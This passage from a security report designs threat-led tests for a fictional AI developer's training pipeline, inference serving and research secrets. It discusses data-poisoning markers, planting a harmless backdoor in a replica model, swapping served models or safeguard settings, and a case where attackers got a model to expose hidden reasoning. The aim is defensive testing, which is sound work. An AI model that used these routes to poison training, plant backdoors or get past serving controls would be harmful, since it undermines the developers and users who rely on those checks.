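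A digital signature on training code shows that an authorised process approved the code and that nobody has changed it since. Testers would capture the flag by adding a harmless line to the code and getting it signed, whether a reviewer approved the line without reading it or the testers controlled the system that builds the package. Reading the code to steal its ideas is a separate objective.

The team should check what the signature covers. If it covers the program but not the settings file, an intruder could make a run use a different dataset without changing the signed program. The flag should therefore include any setting that could change what the model learns.

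Inert markers have a precedent. Miyazono's *Preventing AI Sleeper Agents* proposed a $250 million American pilot programme in which red teams would try "benign but detectable" poisoning of training data sources. For Larkfield, a marker could be an ordinary paragraph containing a random string. Testers would prove very little by putting one on a public website and waiting for Larkfield to collect it, because the company collects public text on purpose. The flag should require testers to add the markers after screening, or to change a dataset that staff have already approved.

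Planting a single marker may also be too easy. The control team could ask for 250, the number that worked in the 2025 study, to test whether anyone notices a change of that size. It should keep a list of the markers and withdraw that version of the dataset before a training run reads it. If Larkfield uses write-once storage, which *AI Integrity* recommends to prevent tampering, it should plan these steps before the test, because nobody could delete the markers afterwards.

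Testers who capture this flag have shown that somebody could write to the dataset. They have not beaten the poison filters, since a good filter should let a dull paragraph through. A real attacker would still need poison that works.

The checkpoint flag depends on hashes, short fingerprints computed from files. The weights change constantly during training, so there is no fixed fingerprint to check them against. A saved checkpoint is an ordinary file, which the cluster can hash and sign immediately. The test shows whether the loading process checks the signature before resuming a run. But if an intruder altered the model before the cluster saved it, the bad checkpoint would still get a valid signature. A full record of every training step might expose such a change, though *AI Integrity* warns that the storage needed would probably be a major bottleneck.

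Larkfield could reuse the same flag at release, with a stand-in for the finished model. Testers would try to get an altered version of the stand-in past the people who approve the release and past the check that the model being released matches the evaluated one.

Halting a training run may do little damage if its checkpoints survive. Suppose Larkfield's cluster costs $40,000 an hour and saves a checkpoint every hour. With a sudden halt, Larkfield would lose at most an hour's work, plus the time needed to restart. But a 60-day run would cost $57.6 million, and an intruder who halted it on the last day and deleted every checkpoint could destroy nearly all of that. The team should therefore pair the scheduler flag with an attempt to delete a stand-in checkpoint and its backup. Larkfield has a serious problem if testers can do both, and a lesser one if they can only stop the job, unless they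 can stop it repeatedly.

### Live systems and replicas

Bank testers may not interrupt a critical function on purpose, and a developer has similar reasons for caution. Nobody would approve a test that deliberately poisoned a $57.6 million run. The effects of a change might also appear long after a twelve-week attack has ended. Testers might change a dataset in January, a run might read it in March, and customers might first use the finished model in July. Even then, a backdoor could stay hidden until somebody used the trigger. Flags on the live system can therefore show that testers could write to the training path, but not what the change would have done to the model.

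Larkfield could leave the markers in the data and test the finished model for them months later. If the model reproduced one of the random strings, the text had clearly reached it. But the model might train on a marker and never reproduce it, so failure to reproduce it would not show that the marker never reached the model. Larkfield would also have added unwanted text to a product to confirm something it should already know from its data records.

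A small replica is a better way to study effects. Larkfield could copy its training software to an isolated cluster, train a small model and plant a harmless backdoor, such as an agreed nonsense word that appears after a trigger. It could then put the model through post-training and give it to evaluators who don't know the trigger. A common estimate of training compute is six times the number of parameters times the number of tokens. For a model with 600 million parameters trained on 12 billion tokens, that gives about 4 × 10<sup>19</sup> operations. A run at the 10<sup>26</sup> threshold in the American proposal by Mitch and colleagues would need over two million times as much.

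| Question | Live system | Small replica |
|---|---|---|
| Could an intruder reach the training path? | Yes, if testers start from outside | Cannot show this |
| Would the security staff notice? | Shows how they react during normal work | Cannot show this, because the replica is isolated |
| Would the change affect a model? | Cannot show this | Shows it for a small model |
| Would evaluators find a backdoor? | Cannot show this | Shows it for that backdoor and that model |
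| Could the company recover? | Shows whether backups are out of the intruder's reach | Lets staff destroy checkpoints and practise restarting |

A replica is cheap because it is small, but its results may not hold at full scale. The experiments by Souly, Hu and Graf and their colleagues gave conflicting results on how model size affects poisoning, so Larkfield could not confidently apply a result from 600 million parameters to its model of 1 trillion. A replica is also likely to lack the forgotten accounts and hastily granted exceptions that an intruder would look for in the real cluster.

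The two tests are most useful when they involve the same kind of change. If testers added 250 markers to the live dataset, the replica should receive 250 poisoned documents of similar length at the same point in the pipeline. If they got a line of code signed, the replica should run code that the same route would have let through. Otherwise Larkfield might learn that an intruder could make one kind of change and that a different kind would be harmful.

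A captured flag also means that models Larkfield has already released may have been tampered with. If testers could get altered code signed in March, somebody else may have done so the previous year. The company should search its records for earlier use of the same route and compare old datasets, code packages and checkpoints with their recorded hashes. Where those records are missing, it may not be able to tell whether an earlier model was affected.

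## Flags for inference serving

Inference serving is similar enough to a bank's payment service that the bank flags need little rewriting. One difference is that Larkfield's serving machines need its most valuable secret, the model weights, to answer any question, while a bank can run its payment system without loading its most valuable secret into it.

### The path of a request

Developers arrange the details differently, but a customer's question passes through roughly these steps:

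| Step | What happens | Nearest step in a bank payment |
|---|---|---|
| Gateway | Accepts the request and turns away malformed or excessive traffic | Payment gateway |
| Account check | Confirms who is asking, which models they can use and how much they can still spend | Login and check of funds |
| Input safeguards | Screen the question for dangerous uses | Fraud and sanctions screening |
| Routing | Picks a region, a model version and a machine with spare capacity | Choice of payment network |
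| Model | Accelerators with the weights in memory write the answer one token at a time | Settlement |
| Output safeguards | Screen the answer and can cut it off | Final check before release |
| Logs | Record the exchange for billing, repairs and investigations of misuse | Transaction records |
| Response | Returns the answer through the gateway | Confirmation |

Both flags in the ECB's interbank example also apply to inference serving. An attacker who wanted disruption would stop the answers, while a subtler one would serve them from the wrong model, much as a thief redirects payments to the wrong account. The second attack may be harder to detect at Larkfield than at a bank. Two banks can find an altered payment by comparing their records at the end of the day, but a model can give different answers to the same question, so a customer has no correct answer to compare with an altered one.

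Serving also creates more copies of the weights. Suppose each serving machine has eight accelerators with 200 gigabytes of memory apiece. Each machine then has 1.6 terabytes, too little for a 2-terabyte model, so Larkfield splits every copy across two machines. With 400 machines, it would have 200 full copies in memory, although its inventory lists only three serving locations.

RAND points out that customers expect to reach a model online at any time, which limits how far a developer can isolate these copies. Caps on outgoing data also help less here. If Larkfield sends out 100 gigabytes of answers a day, its 4-bit weights are only as large as five days of normal traffic.

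### What testers would have to do

No known standard sets flags for serving, so these four adapt the bank examples:

| Flag | Property threatened | Proof of capture | False success to exclude |
|---|---|---|---|
| Interrupt a serving region | Availability | Testers take a dummy region out of service, using rights that also cover a live one | Testers stop one machine and the traffic moves to another |
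| Serve an unapproved model or safeguard setting | Integrity | The control team's test account gets an answer from the marked version | The marked version runs only in a staging area that serves nobody |
| Read customer conversations | Confidentiality | Testers return a random code from an invented customer's conversation | Testers log in with that customer's password |
| Read weights in use | Confidentiality | Testers return a code from a stand-in model in accelerator memory | Testers control the machine but cannot read the accelerator's memory |

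A region is a group of machines that serves customers from one location. For the first flag, the control team could set up a small dummy region that answers only automated test questions but is controlled by the same management system as the live ones. Testers could take down the dummy region to show that they could cause an outage, and no customer would lose service. Flooding the real gateway with traffic should be off limits, because testers could prove that it worked only by causing a real outage.

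How much the flag matters depends on spare capacity. Suppose Larkfield's own machines and its two clouds each carry a third of the traffic. If all three are running at 60 percent of capacity and one fails, the other two can carry the full load at 90 percent. If they are running at 80 percent, the other two would need to run at 120 percent, so losing one could slow or stop the service everywhere. The report should give these figures along with the captured flag.

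Testers could also switch off the safeguards in the dummy region. If the region stops answering, Larkfield has an availability problem. If it keeps answering, an attacker could remove the safeguards just by crashing them, which seems worse for a model with dangerous abilities. An engineer may have configured the region to keep answering years earlier, to avoid annoying customers.

In Larkfield's second scenario, testers alter a finished model on its way to the serving machines, and the scenario ends at the integrity flag. The marked version could be the approved model with one harmless difference, such as a random code at the end of each answer. Testers would have to get it into live service, but the routing rules should send it only requests from the control team's test account. Developers often move customers between model versions to compare them, so a swap may look like ordinary work.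 The control team should record how long the marked version stays up before anybody asks about it.

Checking the hash of the weight file would catch a swapped model, but an attacker could leave the weights alone and change the safeguards around them. The control team could therefore add a rule that blocks a harmless nonsense word, then ask testers to change the live configuration so that the word gets through. Disguising the word to get past the filter shouldn't count, because that would be model red teaming and would not show that anyone could alter Larkfield's systems.

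For the conversation flag, the control team would invent a customer, hold some conversations that contain random codes, and give testers only the customer's name. The team has to look beyond the main log, because conversations also end up in backups, support tools and the systems that staff use to investigate misuse. Such investigations can reveal a lot. In one case in Anthropic's *Threat Intelligence Report September 2026* (2026), the company established that a user had told its model Claude to read roughly 8,400 Telegram posts by an activist to copy the activist's style. A developer needs this access to catch abuse, but an intruder who took over an investigator's account would have it too.

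### Confidential computing

Testers who control a serving machine may be able to read the weights in its accelerators. Confidential computing is meant to prevent this by processing data inside a protected area of the hardware, so that the operating system and its administrators can access only encrypted data.

Thiergart and colleagues describe how this should work on an accelerator:

1. The manufacturer builds in an identity key that the host computer cannot read.
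2. When the accelerator starts, it measures its own firmware and signs the result with a protected key.
3. Whoever holds the weights checks that signature before sending anything, a step called remote attestation.
4. The accelerator blocks the host from its memory, then decrypts the weights and the customer's question.
5. It encrypts the answer before it lets the host back in.

With all of this in place, a dishonest cloud administrator could handle Larkfield's weights but not read them. The administrator could still turn the machine off, so confidential computing does not help with the availability flag. It would help with the integrity flag only if the signed measurements covered the model and its safeguards as well as the firmware.

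Current accelerators fall short of this design. On Nvidia's Blackwell chips, memory isolation and code checks depend on a protected area in the host's main processor. Thiergart and colleagues want the accelerator to control them itself, because a flaw in the processor could otherwise expose the weights. Commercial vendors also don't promise to resist physical attacks, such as opening the machine or tapping the connections between accelerators. Those connections matter here because Larkfield spreads each copy of the model over sixteen accelerators.

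Current products also cannot stop composition attacks, in which every step of the theft is permitted. Thiergart and colleagues see two promising approaches. Ascend-CC, a research design from 2024, does not require the owner to trust the main processor, and it checks the sequence of tasks as well as each task. The other restricts the accelerator to a few large combined programs that have been verified not to leak data, alone or together. A developer could do this without the chip vendor's help, but the software would be more complicated. Changes to the chips take years, so developers have to ask for them while vendors are still designing the hardware.

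The report therefore needs to word a failed attempt on the memory flag carefully. If testers had administrator rights on the host and still could not read the stand-in, the isolation held against that kind of intruder, but Larkfield would have learned nothing about an intruder who can physically open the machine. To test that, it could give testers a spare machine in a laboratory, loaded with a stand-in, and let them take it apart. The control team should also put half of the code in each of the two machines that share a copy of the model, so that it can tell from the recovered code how much of the model the testers reached.

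### Distillation

A rival could get some of the model's value through distillation, by training its own model on the answers, without capturing any of these flags. Companies routinely distil their own models to make cheaper versions. OpenAI's *Disrupting a coordinated model-distillation campaign* uses "adversarial distillation" to mean systematic, unauthorised distillation from a model's outputs or reasoning.

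Developers have begun to publish figures on distillation attacks. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) described three campaigns by Chinese laboratories, totalling over 16 million exchanges through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. In June, Ofonagoro (2026), in *Anthropic Accuses Alibaba of Extracting 28M Claude Responses*, reported on a fourth. By September, according to ThePrint, Anthropic had attributed more than 151 million exchanges to Alibaba and disrupted attacks from seven laboratories. Johnson (2026), in *OpenAI reveals ‘novel’ encryption bypass used in distillation attack*, gives the figures for OpenAI's largest disclosed case, which was smaller but more inventive.

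| Campaign | Reported scale | Source |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | Over 150,000 exchanges | Anthropic |
| Moonshot AI | Over 3.4 million exchanges | Anthropic |
| MiniMax | Over 13 million exchanges | Anthropic |
| Alibaba, May to July 2026 | Over 151 million exchanges, with a peak of nearly 3 million a day from more than 3,500 accounts | ThePrint |
| Extraction of OpenAI's hidden reasoning, July 2026 | 16,000 prompts from 4,000 users in two days; 15,000 suspicious users by 28 July | Johnson |

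These numbers come from companies that compete with the laboratories they accuse, and Anthropic uses its findings to argue for export controls on chips. Anthropic says it traced the three campaigns in its February report with high confidence, using network addresses, account data and, in some cases, evidence from other companies. OpenAI linked a "core cluster" of its case to Moonshot but, as Johnson notes, published no technical evidence. *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies* (2026), an advisory from the US agencies NSA, CISA and FBI, supports the general picture. It names six companies and says they have extracted billions of tokens since at least late 2024.

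None of this gives the rival the weights. At an assumed 1,000 tokens per exchange, 151 million exchanges would fill about 600 gigabytes, slightly more than Larkfield's 4-bit model. But that text only records the model's outputs. The rival still has to train its own model on it, will probably get an imperfect imitation, and has to collect more outputs when the original improves. MiniMax redirected nearly half its traffic within 24 hours when Anthropic released a new model. A thief with the weights would have the whole model at once, and Larkfield could not cut off access.

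OpenAI's July case is closer to a break-in. Many models reason through a problem before they answer, and developers hide the full reasoning because it is excellent training material. 凤凰网's *大规模封号来了！OpenAI开打反蒸馏战* (2026) describes an OpenAI experiment in which one copy of a student model learned from full reasoning and another from the summaries and answers that users see. The first generally scored higher on cybersecurity tests. In July, the operators took encrypted reasoning from one conversation and got the model to write it out in plain text in another. They defeated a control that OpenAI had put there to stop them, though they didn't break the encryption or reach any stored conversations.

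That control can have an ordinary flag. Testers would start with customer accounts and try to recover the hidden reasoning from a test conversation. The control team would then compare their text with the stored original, because a model can invent plausible reasoning after the fact. DeepSeek's prompts, for instance, asked Claude to imagine and write out the reasoning behind a finished answer. Such text may be useful for training, but it doesn't show that the hidden reasoning leaked.

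Developers have already tightened this control. Anthropic's *Preserved thinking* says that its newest models accept encrypted reasoning only with the same instructions, tools and messages that produced it, and only from the same account or a linked one. According to 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、AIの「推論」抜き取り対策を公表 攻撃の成功率は社内試験で54％から0.2％に* (2026), the average success rate of extraction attacks in OpenAI's internal tests fell from 54.0 percent for GPT-6 Astra to 0.2 percent for GPT-6.2 Astra. At the lower rate, a campaign of a million attempts would still collect 2,000 pieces of reasoning.

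### Can a volume of answers be a flag?

Collecting ordinary answers is harder to turn into a flag, because every paying customer does it. Testers could buy accounts and ask questions for twelve weeks without breaching anything. The natural objective would be to collect a set number of answers on one subject before Larkfield notices.

Any threshold would be somewhat arbitrary. The Alibaba campaign was about a thousand times the size of DeepSeek's, and nobody outside those companies knows how much either campaign improved a model. Suppose the control team chose 150,000 exchanges, DeepSeek's total. Over twelve weeks, that is about 1,800 a day, or 18 a day from each of 100 accounts. Many honest customers send more than that, so to detect the campaign, Larkfield would have to notice that the accounts were working together.

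The published cases suggest that distillation traffic can vary widely. At the peak of the Alibaba campaign, accounts averaged about 860 exchanges a day, while in OpenAI's case each user sent about four prompts in two days. A limit on individual accounts might catch the first pattern but would not catch the second. The American agencies recommend watching for new accounts that immediately use their full allowance, heavy use of cheap subscriptions, and traffic on the scale of a large company's. They also want developers to share information with cloud platforms and resellers, since distillers spread their requests across many providers. One network of resellers in Anthropic's report ran more than 20,000 fraudulent accounts at once and mixed distillation requests with those of unrelated customers.

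"Undetected" also needs a definition. Anthropic found MiniMax's campaign while it was still running, and a developer might sometimes watch such accounts for a while before banning them. The agencies recommend subtly altering the answers sent to suspected distillers to make them less useful, and they report that distillers check the quality of what they receive. Testers who collected 150,000 altered answers would reach the required number without achieving the flag's purpose. The control team should count only unaltered answers that arrived before anyone linked or restricted the accounts.

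Despite these problems, Larkfield could learn something from the exercise that it can't learn from its own monitoring. Anthropic's *Strengthening our defenses against distillation attacks* (2026) says early evidence suggests that new methods have cut the data distillers harvest by around 90 to 99 percent. Applied to 151 million exchanges, that range would leave anywhere from 1.5 million to 15 million. Any developer would also find it hard to count harvesting it has never noticed. In a covert test, the control team knows exactly how many answers the testers took, so it can work out what share the detection systems missed.

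A measurement would therefore be more useful than a pass-or-fail flag. The report could include how many answers the testers collected before the first ban, how many accounts survived, and how many answers Larkfield had altered. This should be a separate exercise and should not count as the scenario aimed at the weights. Testers should ask harmless questions, train nothing on the answers, and avoid resellers that real customers use. OpenAI bans thousands, sometimes tens of thousands, of coordinated accounts in a week, according to 凤凰网, and Larkfield's test should not get innocent customers banned along with the testers.

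### Serving the developer's own staff

Larkfield's engineers may use its next model for months before customers can. Their requests follow a shorter path, probably with a staff login instead of a customer account. That path probably also has fewer safeguards, because some researchers need to study the model without them. An intruder who took over the right staff account could therefore reach a stronger and less restricted model than anyone can buy.

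Thiergart and colleagues would put internal serving inside their isolated network. The model runs in a weight enclave, and staff send it questions from outside. When the model writes code for a research experiment, that code runs with limited privileges in a confined environment elsewhere on the network. This may be less disruptive than it sounds. RAND found that most uses of a model do not require full read access to its weights, so most staff could work through an interface that only returns answers.

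The control team could test access to unreleased models by registering a stand-in model under a code name. It would restrict the stand-in to a dozen employees and have it answer every question with a random code. Testers would capture the flag by returning that code. Neither learning the code name nor getting an answer from a model open to every employee would count. The flag represents a threat to confidentiality even though the weights are not taken, because an intruder with access to an unreleased model could begin distilling it before its launch.

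Larkfield might also miss distillation through a stolen staff account. Defences against distillation are mostly designed to detect fake customers, and a stolen staff account belongs to a real employee. If AI agents already send the internal model millions of requests a day on behalf of engineers, another 150,000 over twelve weeks would be hard to notice. The control team could repeat the volume measurement with a single staff account, and the result might be much worse than with a hundred fake customers.

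The interruption flag also needs an internal version. If Larkfield's security staff use the model to sort through alerts, an attacker could stop internal serving first, then steal something while the staff work more slowly without it. Testers could withdraw the model from a dummy staff region, and defenders could separately practise investigating without it.

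## Flags for algorithmic secrets

Flags for model weights work because the weights are large files that only certain machines hold. An algorithmic secret may be a single sentence that several hundred employees know. Larkfield can set flags on the systems where its researchers record their ideas, but a thief might hear the same idea in a conversation even if testers fail to reach those systems.

### What counts as a secret

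RAND concentrated on weights in 2024 and returned to algorithmic secrets two years later. Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues (2026), in *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights*, define them as new techniques, methods and design know-how that materially improve an AI system. They divide them into three categories:

- pretraining and training, such as new architectures, training algorithms and ways of cleaning data
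- post-training, such as reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which uses people's judgements of a model's answers to improve it
- inference and deployment, such as ways to compress a model or to get better answers from it without retraining

The definition excludes model weights, raw data, computing power and general knowledge that is already public.

Four properties determine how exposed a secret is. One is size, which can range from a few sentences for a tuning trick to tens of thousands of lines of code for a complete training pipeline. Another is how many people have access. Some secrets stay within a small team, but many are useless until engineers across the company can apply them. The third is the medium, such as code, slides or somebody's memory, which affects how a thief would steal the secret. The fourth is whether outsiders can observe the secret in the finished product,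 which a security test can't change. For example, once a company sells a model that visibly reasons before it answers, competitors know that the idea works.

A secret is also worth more to a thief if it transfers to other models and hardware, and if others are likely to take a long time to improve on it or discover it independently.

Brass-Gershovich and colleagues see no strong link between a secret's value and how easy it is to defend. The transformer, the architecture behind most large language models, is simple enough to leak in an overheard phone call. A secret can also exist in several media at once. Larkfield might have the same training recipe in its code, in a design document and in the heads of the people who wrote it. Securing two of these would not protect the third.

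### Stealing a method or a model

A thief who takes a method still has to train a model with it, whereas stolen weights provide a working model immediately, but the thief can use the method again on every later model.

Suppose one of Larkfield's secrets is a method that cuts the computing needed for a training run by 30 percent. A rival without it would have to spend about $82 million to match Larkfield's $57.6 million run. Stealing the finished weights would save the rival that $82 million once, while stealing the method would save it about $25 million on every run of that size. A rival planning at least four such runs would therefore save more by stealing the method.

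But the method has to stay valuable for that long. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues cite an estimate that the computing needed to reach a fixed level of language-model performance halved about every eight months between 2012 and 2023. At that rate, the field would find another 30 percent saving in about four months. The rival might be able to combine the stolen method with newer methods, or the newer methods might replace it.

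A stolen method is also of little use to someone without the chips, data and engineers to apply it, although they could sell it to someone who has them. The study uses the Chinese company DeepSeek to illustrate how good methods can make up for limited hardware. DeepSeek reported spending $5.6 million on computing for the final training run of its V3 model. That figure excludes earlier research, and analysts put the company's total hardware spending at well over $500 million.

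Post-training and inference methods need fewer resources than pretraining methods. A small team could apply them to a downloadable model and might make it much more capable. These methods deserve particular attention if the worry is dangerous use by individuals, whereas a large rival might gain more from a better pretraining method.

### What the experts thought

RAND held a two-day workshop in San Francisco in May 2025. Twenty experts took part, ten in person and ten remotely in their own time. They gave yes-or-no judgements on whether each attack was feasible and whether defences could prevent it. The researchers converted the combined answers to a five-point scale, then compared the scores for attackers and defences to find security levels that were too weak or too strong. The researchers also interviewed eight experts and searched the literature for real cases.

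The resulting catalogue has 44 attack vectors, of which 38 come from RAND's 2024 work on model weights. Five of the six new ones depend on somebody seeing, hearing or remembering something: surveillance from outside a building, surveillance inside it, reading over somebody's shoulder, getting employees to reveal secrets in conversation, and relying on former employees. The sixth is poisoning a model's training data so that the model later leaks secrets.

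The experts rated gathering human intelligence and exploiting weaknesses in a company's staff and procedures as highly feasible for every class of attacker. Even amateurs could exploit exposed passwords, badly configured systems or former employees. A 2016 study cited by Brass-Gershovich and colleagues provides some experimental support. Security testers tried to read sensitive information off screens and desks at 46 companies and succeeded in 91 percent of attempts. About half of all attempts took less than 15 minutes.

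The five-point ratings are weaker evidence than they may seem. The experts answered yes or no, so a high score means that many of them considered an attack feasible, not that it usually works. The sample was small, with twenty invited people, and those who met in person may have influenced one another. The study lists only one participant under AI research, compared with eight under security engineering or security leadership, so it is a better guide to how secrets leak than to how much protecting them would slow research. AI agents also do more of the leading developers' research now than they did at the time of the workshop.

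The study uses the ratings to set five insight security levels, which face the same five classes of attacker as RAND's levels for weights:

| Level | Attackers it should stop | Examples of what it adds |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Amateurs | Confidentiality agreements that name algorithmic secrets; internal test models kept off the public internet |
| 2 | Opportunistic professionals | Sharing only with teams that need to know; formal exit procedures for departing staff |
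| 3 | Crime syndicates and insiders | Formal compartments with lists of authorised people; controls on copying text and capturing screens |
| 4 | Most standard operations by leading state groups | Encryption that separates compartments; travel rules; a duty to report relationships |
| 5 | Most top-priority state operations | No remote work on the secrets; nobody in more than one top compartment; living quarters on site |

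A compartment is a group of secrets, systems and people that the company separates from the rest. The levels add to the protections for weights, and a company can choose different levels for its weights and its secrets, such as level 4 for weights and level 2 for secrets. The levels cover only secrecy, so Larkfield couldn't use them to judge whether somebody could corrupt its research.

The SL5 draft treats algorithmic secrets more lightly than weights in some ways. Thiergart and colleagues place research experiments run by AI models outside the weight enclaves, so the enclaves' cap on outgoing data does not cover them. Their construction rules also depend on whether a company wants to prevent the theft of algorithmic secrets or only of weights and keys. A developer could therefore plan for SL5 with only weights and keys in mind and build offices where conversations are too easy to overhear.

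### The OpenAI forum and the Ding case

In early 2023, a hacker got into OpenAI's internal messaging systems and took details about the design of its technology from a forum where employees discussed their latest work. The Star's *A hacker stole OpenAI secrets, raising fears that others could, too* (2024), which carries the New York Times report, adds that the intruder did not reach the systems where OpenAI houses and builds its AI. In a test with flags only on those systems, this attacker would have failed despite taking the design details.

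According to Fortune (2024), OpenAI told its employees about the hacker's theft in April 2023 but did not tell the public or the FBI. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a technical programme manager there, then wrote to the board that the company was doing too little to stop foreign governments from stealing its secrets. The hacker apparently had no link to a government. Public accounts don't specify which details the hacker took, so the harm is hard to judge.

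The case of Linwei Ding, a former Google software engineer, is much better documented. Ding worked on the software for Google's AI data centres and had permission to see confidential information about them. The Department of Justice's *Superseding Indictment* (2025) alleges that he uploaded more than 1,000 confidential files to a personal account between May 2022 and May 2023. He first copied their contents into a notes application on his work laptop and converted the notes to PDFs, which helped him avoid immediate detection.

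Google already had several of the defences that the RAND study recommends. It logged file transfers, looked for suspicious patterns in access records and restricted the most sensitive information to employees whose jobs related to it. In December 2023, it noticed a further upload and questioned Ding, who signed a statement that he had deleted everything. Google found the earlier uploads only around 29 December, 19 months after they began, having learned that he had presented himself to investors in Beijing as the chief executive of a start-up.

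A jury convicted Ding in January 2026 on seven counts of economic espionage and seven of trade-secret theft. In August, the judge threw out the espionage counts because the evidence did not show that Ding intended to benefit the Chinese government or knew that he would, but the theft convictions stood (Reuters, *Ex-Google engineer’s conviction for stealing AI secrets partially overturned*, 2026). Ding received one day less than a year in prison, two years of supervised release and nearly $190,000 in restitution (Miller, *Former Google engineer sentenced to US prison for stealing AI trade secrets*, 2026). He is appealing, and the US State Department has imposed sanctions on his business network (MLex, *Former Google engineer Ding’s company sanctioned over US AI trade-secret theft*).

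Law360's *Ex-Google Engineer Wins Partial Acquittal After IP Theft Trial* reports that the judge found the evidence showed an "ad hoc, disorganized and feeble" theft. This finding helped Ding's defence against the espionage charges, but it is discouraging for security teams, because such a theft went unnoticed for more than a year at a company with far more security staff than most.

Ding's lawyer told the jury that Ding never used, transferred or tried to sell the documents, according to Bloomberg Government's *Google AI Espionage Trial Ends With Focus on Engineer’s Intent* (2026). Threat-led tests have a similar limit, because testers can show that they obtained a secret but not that a rival could have used it to build a better model.

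The case is also an imperfect example of stolen algorithmic secrets. The files described chips, networking hardware and the software that makes thousands of chips work together. Some of this is clearly know-how for training and running models, but the chip designs fit RAND's definition less well.

### Four stand-ins for a secret

An algorithmic secret may be stored in several systems or in none, and someone who reads and remembers it leaves only an ordinary access record. The control team therefore has to invent things for testers to find. The four flags below are again analogous to the bank examples, and all involve a threat to confidentiality.

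| Flag | Proof of capture | False success to exclude | What it misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Read a planted research document | Testers return a random code from its text | Testers find the file but cannot open it | The same kind of idea in chats, slides and memories |
| Cross a compartment boundary | Using an account from one project, testers return a code from another | The account already had permission for both | Theft by somebody who belongs in the compartment |
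| Remove a marked code repository | A stand-in repository arrives outside the company with its marker intact | Testers move it only to another company system | Somebody who explains the idea in their own words |
| Learn an invented technique | Testers report details that the control team made up | Testers guess the details or find them in published research | Whether staff would give away a real secret, and whether a thief could use it |

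The planted document is the simplest of these. The control team would give it the same permissions as real research notes, and would probably want one in each place where researchers keep notes. In the OpenAI case, the hacker read the forum and would not have found a document planted in the code repository. Larkfield's list of supporting systems includes internal documents but not its messaging system, so the control team should add the messaging system to the list.

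The title of a research document can give away the whole idea, for example by naming the step that Larkfield has learned to leave out, whereas testers gain almost nothing from seeing only the name of a weights file. The team could put one code in the title and another in the text, and report them separately. Company-wide search is also worth checking, because it may show the opening lines of documents that the searcher cannot open.

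For the boundary flag, testers would need an ordinary researcher's account, which they could take over or receive as a leg-up. They might then find the other project's code in a shared backup or get it from an internal coding assistant. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues warn that an assistant with access to all the company's code can reveal parts of it to employees who have no permission to see them. If Larkfield has no compartments, the testers would capture this flag at once, so the company could skip the attempt.

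The boundary flag would not have helped against Ding, who was already inside the boundary. The marked repository is more relevant to his case if testers start with an account that is allowed to read it. This head start makes most bank scenarios less realistic, but here it reproduces the threat. The useful result is how long it takes somebody to notice that the material has left. Testers should try taking the material out in both its original form and an altered one, because software that recognises a file may not recognise the same text elsewhere.

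The test lasts only twelve weeks, compared with 19 months in Ding's case, so the defenders may notice nothing before it ends. The control team could then name the account and ask them to work out what data it took. Google did this quickly once it had a reason to search Ding's history. If Larkfield's defenders could not, the company would need to fix its records as well as its alarms.

### Transfer limits and small files

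Measuring the transfer rate, the most informative part of the flag for stored weights, is nearly useless for secrets. Suppose Larkfield's training code has 50,000 lines of about 40 characters each. It would fill 2 megabytes, a millionth of the size of the model's weights:

| What leaves the company | Size | Time at 1 megabit per second |
|---|---|---|
| Full weights | 2 terabytes | 185 days |
| Training code | 2 megabytes | 16 seconds |
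| A 100-word description of one method | About 600 bytes | 0.005 seconds |

An annual limit on outbound data of 5 percent of the weights' size would let 50,000 copies of the code out. If Larkfield tightened the limit enough to keep all the code in, its researchers could no longer send email.

### Inventing a technique

Of the four flags, only the invented technique resembles knowledge. The control team would describe a fictional method in several places, such as a design document, a chat thread, a slide and a code comment, and give a different value for one setting in each. Testers would have to explain the method and report the value, which would show where they had learned of it. If the value had four digits, a guess would have a one in 10,000 chance of being right.

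Security teams similarly find leakers by giving each suspect a slightly different version of a document and seeing which version leaks. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues include these "canary traps" at level 4.

Larkfield's own researchers may believe the technique works. Somebody could spend a week of computing on it, or an AI agent could read about it overnight and start an experiment before anyone arrives at work. The team could describe it as a failed experiment, so nobody has a reason to repeat it. This would still be a realistic secret, because knowing what doesn't work saves a rival time and money. But a false report of failure might put a researcher off a good idea. The safest choice is probably an old experiment that really did fail, with a new name and different numbers. The team should keep the flag out of Larkfield's training data and remove it after the test.

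Employees also won't discuss an invented technique with colleagues, mention it in interviews with job candidates or take it with them when they leave, as they do with a promising real one. The control team could brief a few employees on the technique and have testers try to draw the details out of them, but people who know about the test will be more careful than usual. Approaching employees who don't know about the test raises legal and ethical problems, which limits how far it can go in the area that worried the experts most.

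### Testers who learn real secrets

Testers can take the stand-in without touching the real weights, but they can't search a research archive for a planted document without reading some of the real ones, and Larkfield can't delete what they remember. A testing firm that works for several developers could learn the best ideas of each, even if every employee behaves honestly. A tester who later joins a rival would pose much the same risk as a former researcher.

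Larkfield can reduce this exposure but not eliminate it. The control team could tell testers to search for an unusual word that appears only in the planted material, and to stop if they open a real document by mistake. The access logs would show which documents they had read. The team could also put the planted material in a workspace that contains only old or published research but has the same permissions as a sensitive one. These measures would make the test safer but somewhat less realistic, since a real thief has to work out which of 10,000 documents matter.

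For the most valuable secrets, Larkfield may prefer that outside testers stop once they have shown they can open the workspace. A Larkfield employee on the control team who has permission to read the contents would then confirm what was inside.

### Compartments or a short list

Brass-Gershovich and colleagues doubt that protecting a few crown jewels is enough for algorithmic secrets, because important ideas are often small, easy to share and scattered across the company. They build their framework around compartments instead, to reduce how many places hold a secret and how many people know all of it.

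Suppose Larkfield has 400 researchers and 40 secrets. If everyone can read everything, an intruder with one researcher's account gets all 40. If the company creates eight compartments, each with 50 researchers and five secrets, the same intruder gets five. Compartments limit the loss even if Larkfield has misjudged which secrets matter most, whereas a short list protects only the secrets on it.

Compartments can also slow research. In the same example, eight compartments reduce the number of pairs of researchers who can discuss their work freely from 79,800 to 9,800. Most of the separated pairs would never have talked anyway, since people mainly talk to their own team, but some of the lost conversations would have led to new methods. If compartments made Larkfield's research 10 percent slower, which is a guess, and its progress otherwise followed the historical trend, it would need about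 11 percent more computing after a year to get the same results. If the slowdown continued every year, it could eventually set a company back more than a theft would have.

The experts in RAND's study agreed that secrets need fairly sophisticated compartments, but disagreed about whether to adopt the measures that would hurt productivity most. Both sides mostly accepted that the threat was real and that strong security would slow work, but they differed over whether protecting the secrets justified the lost productivity. The rule against working in more than one top compartment is especially hard on AI researchers, who often need to combine ideas from several areas.

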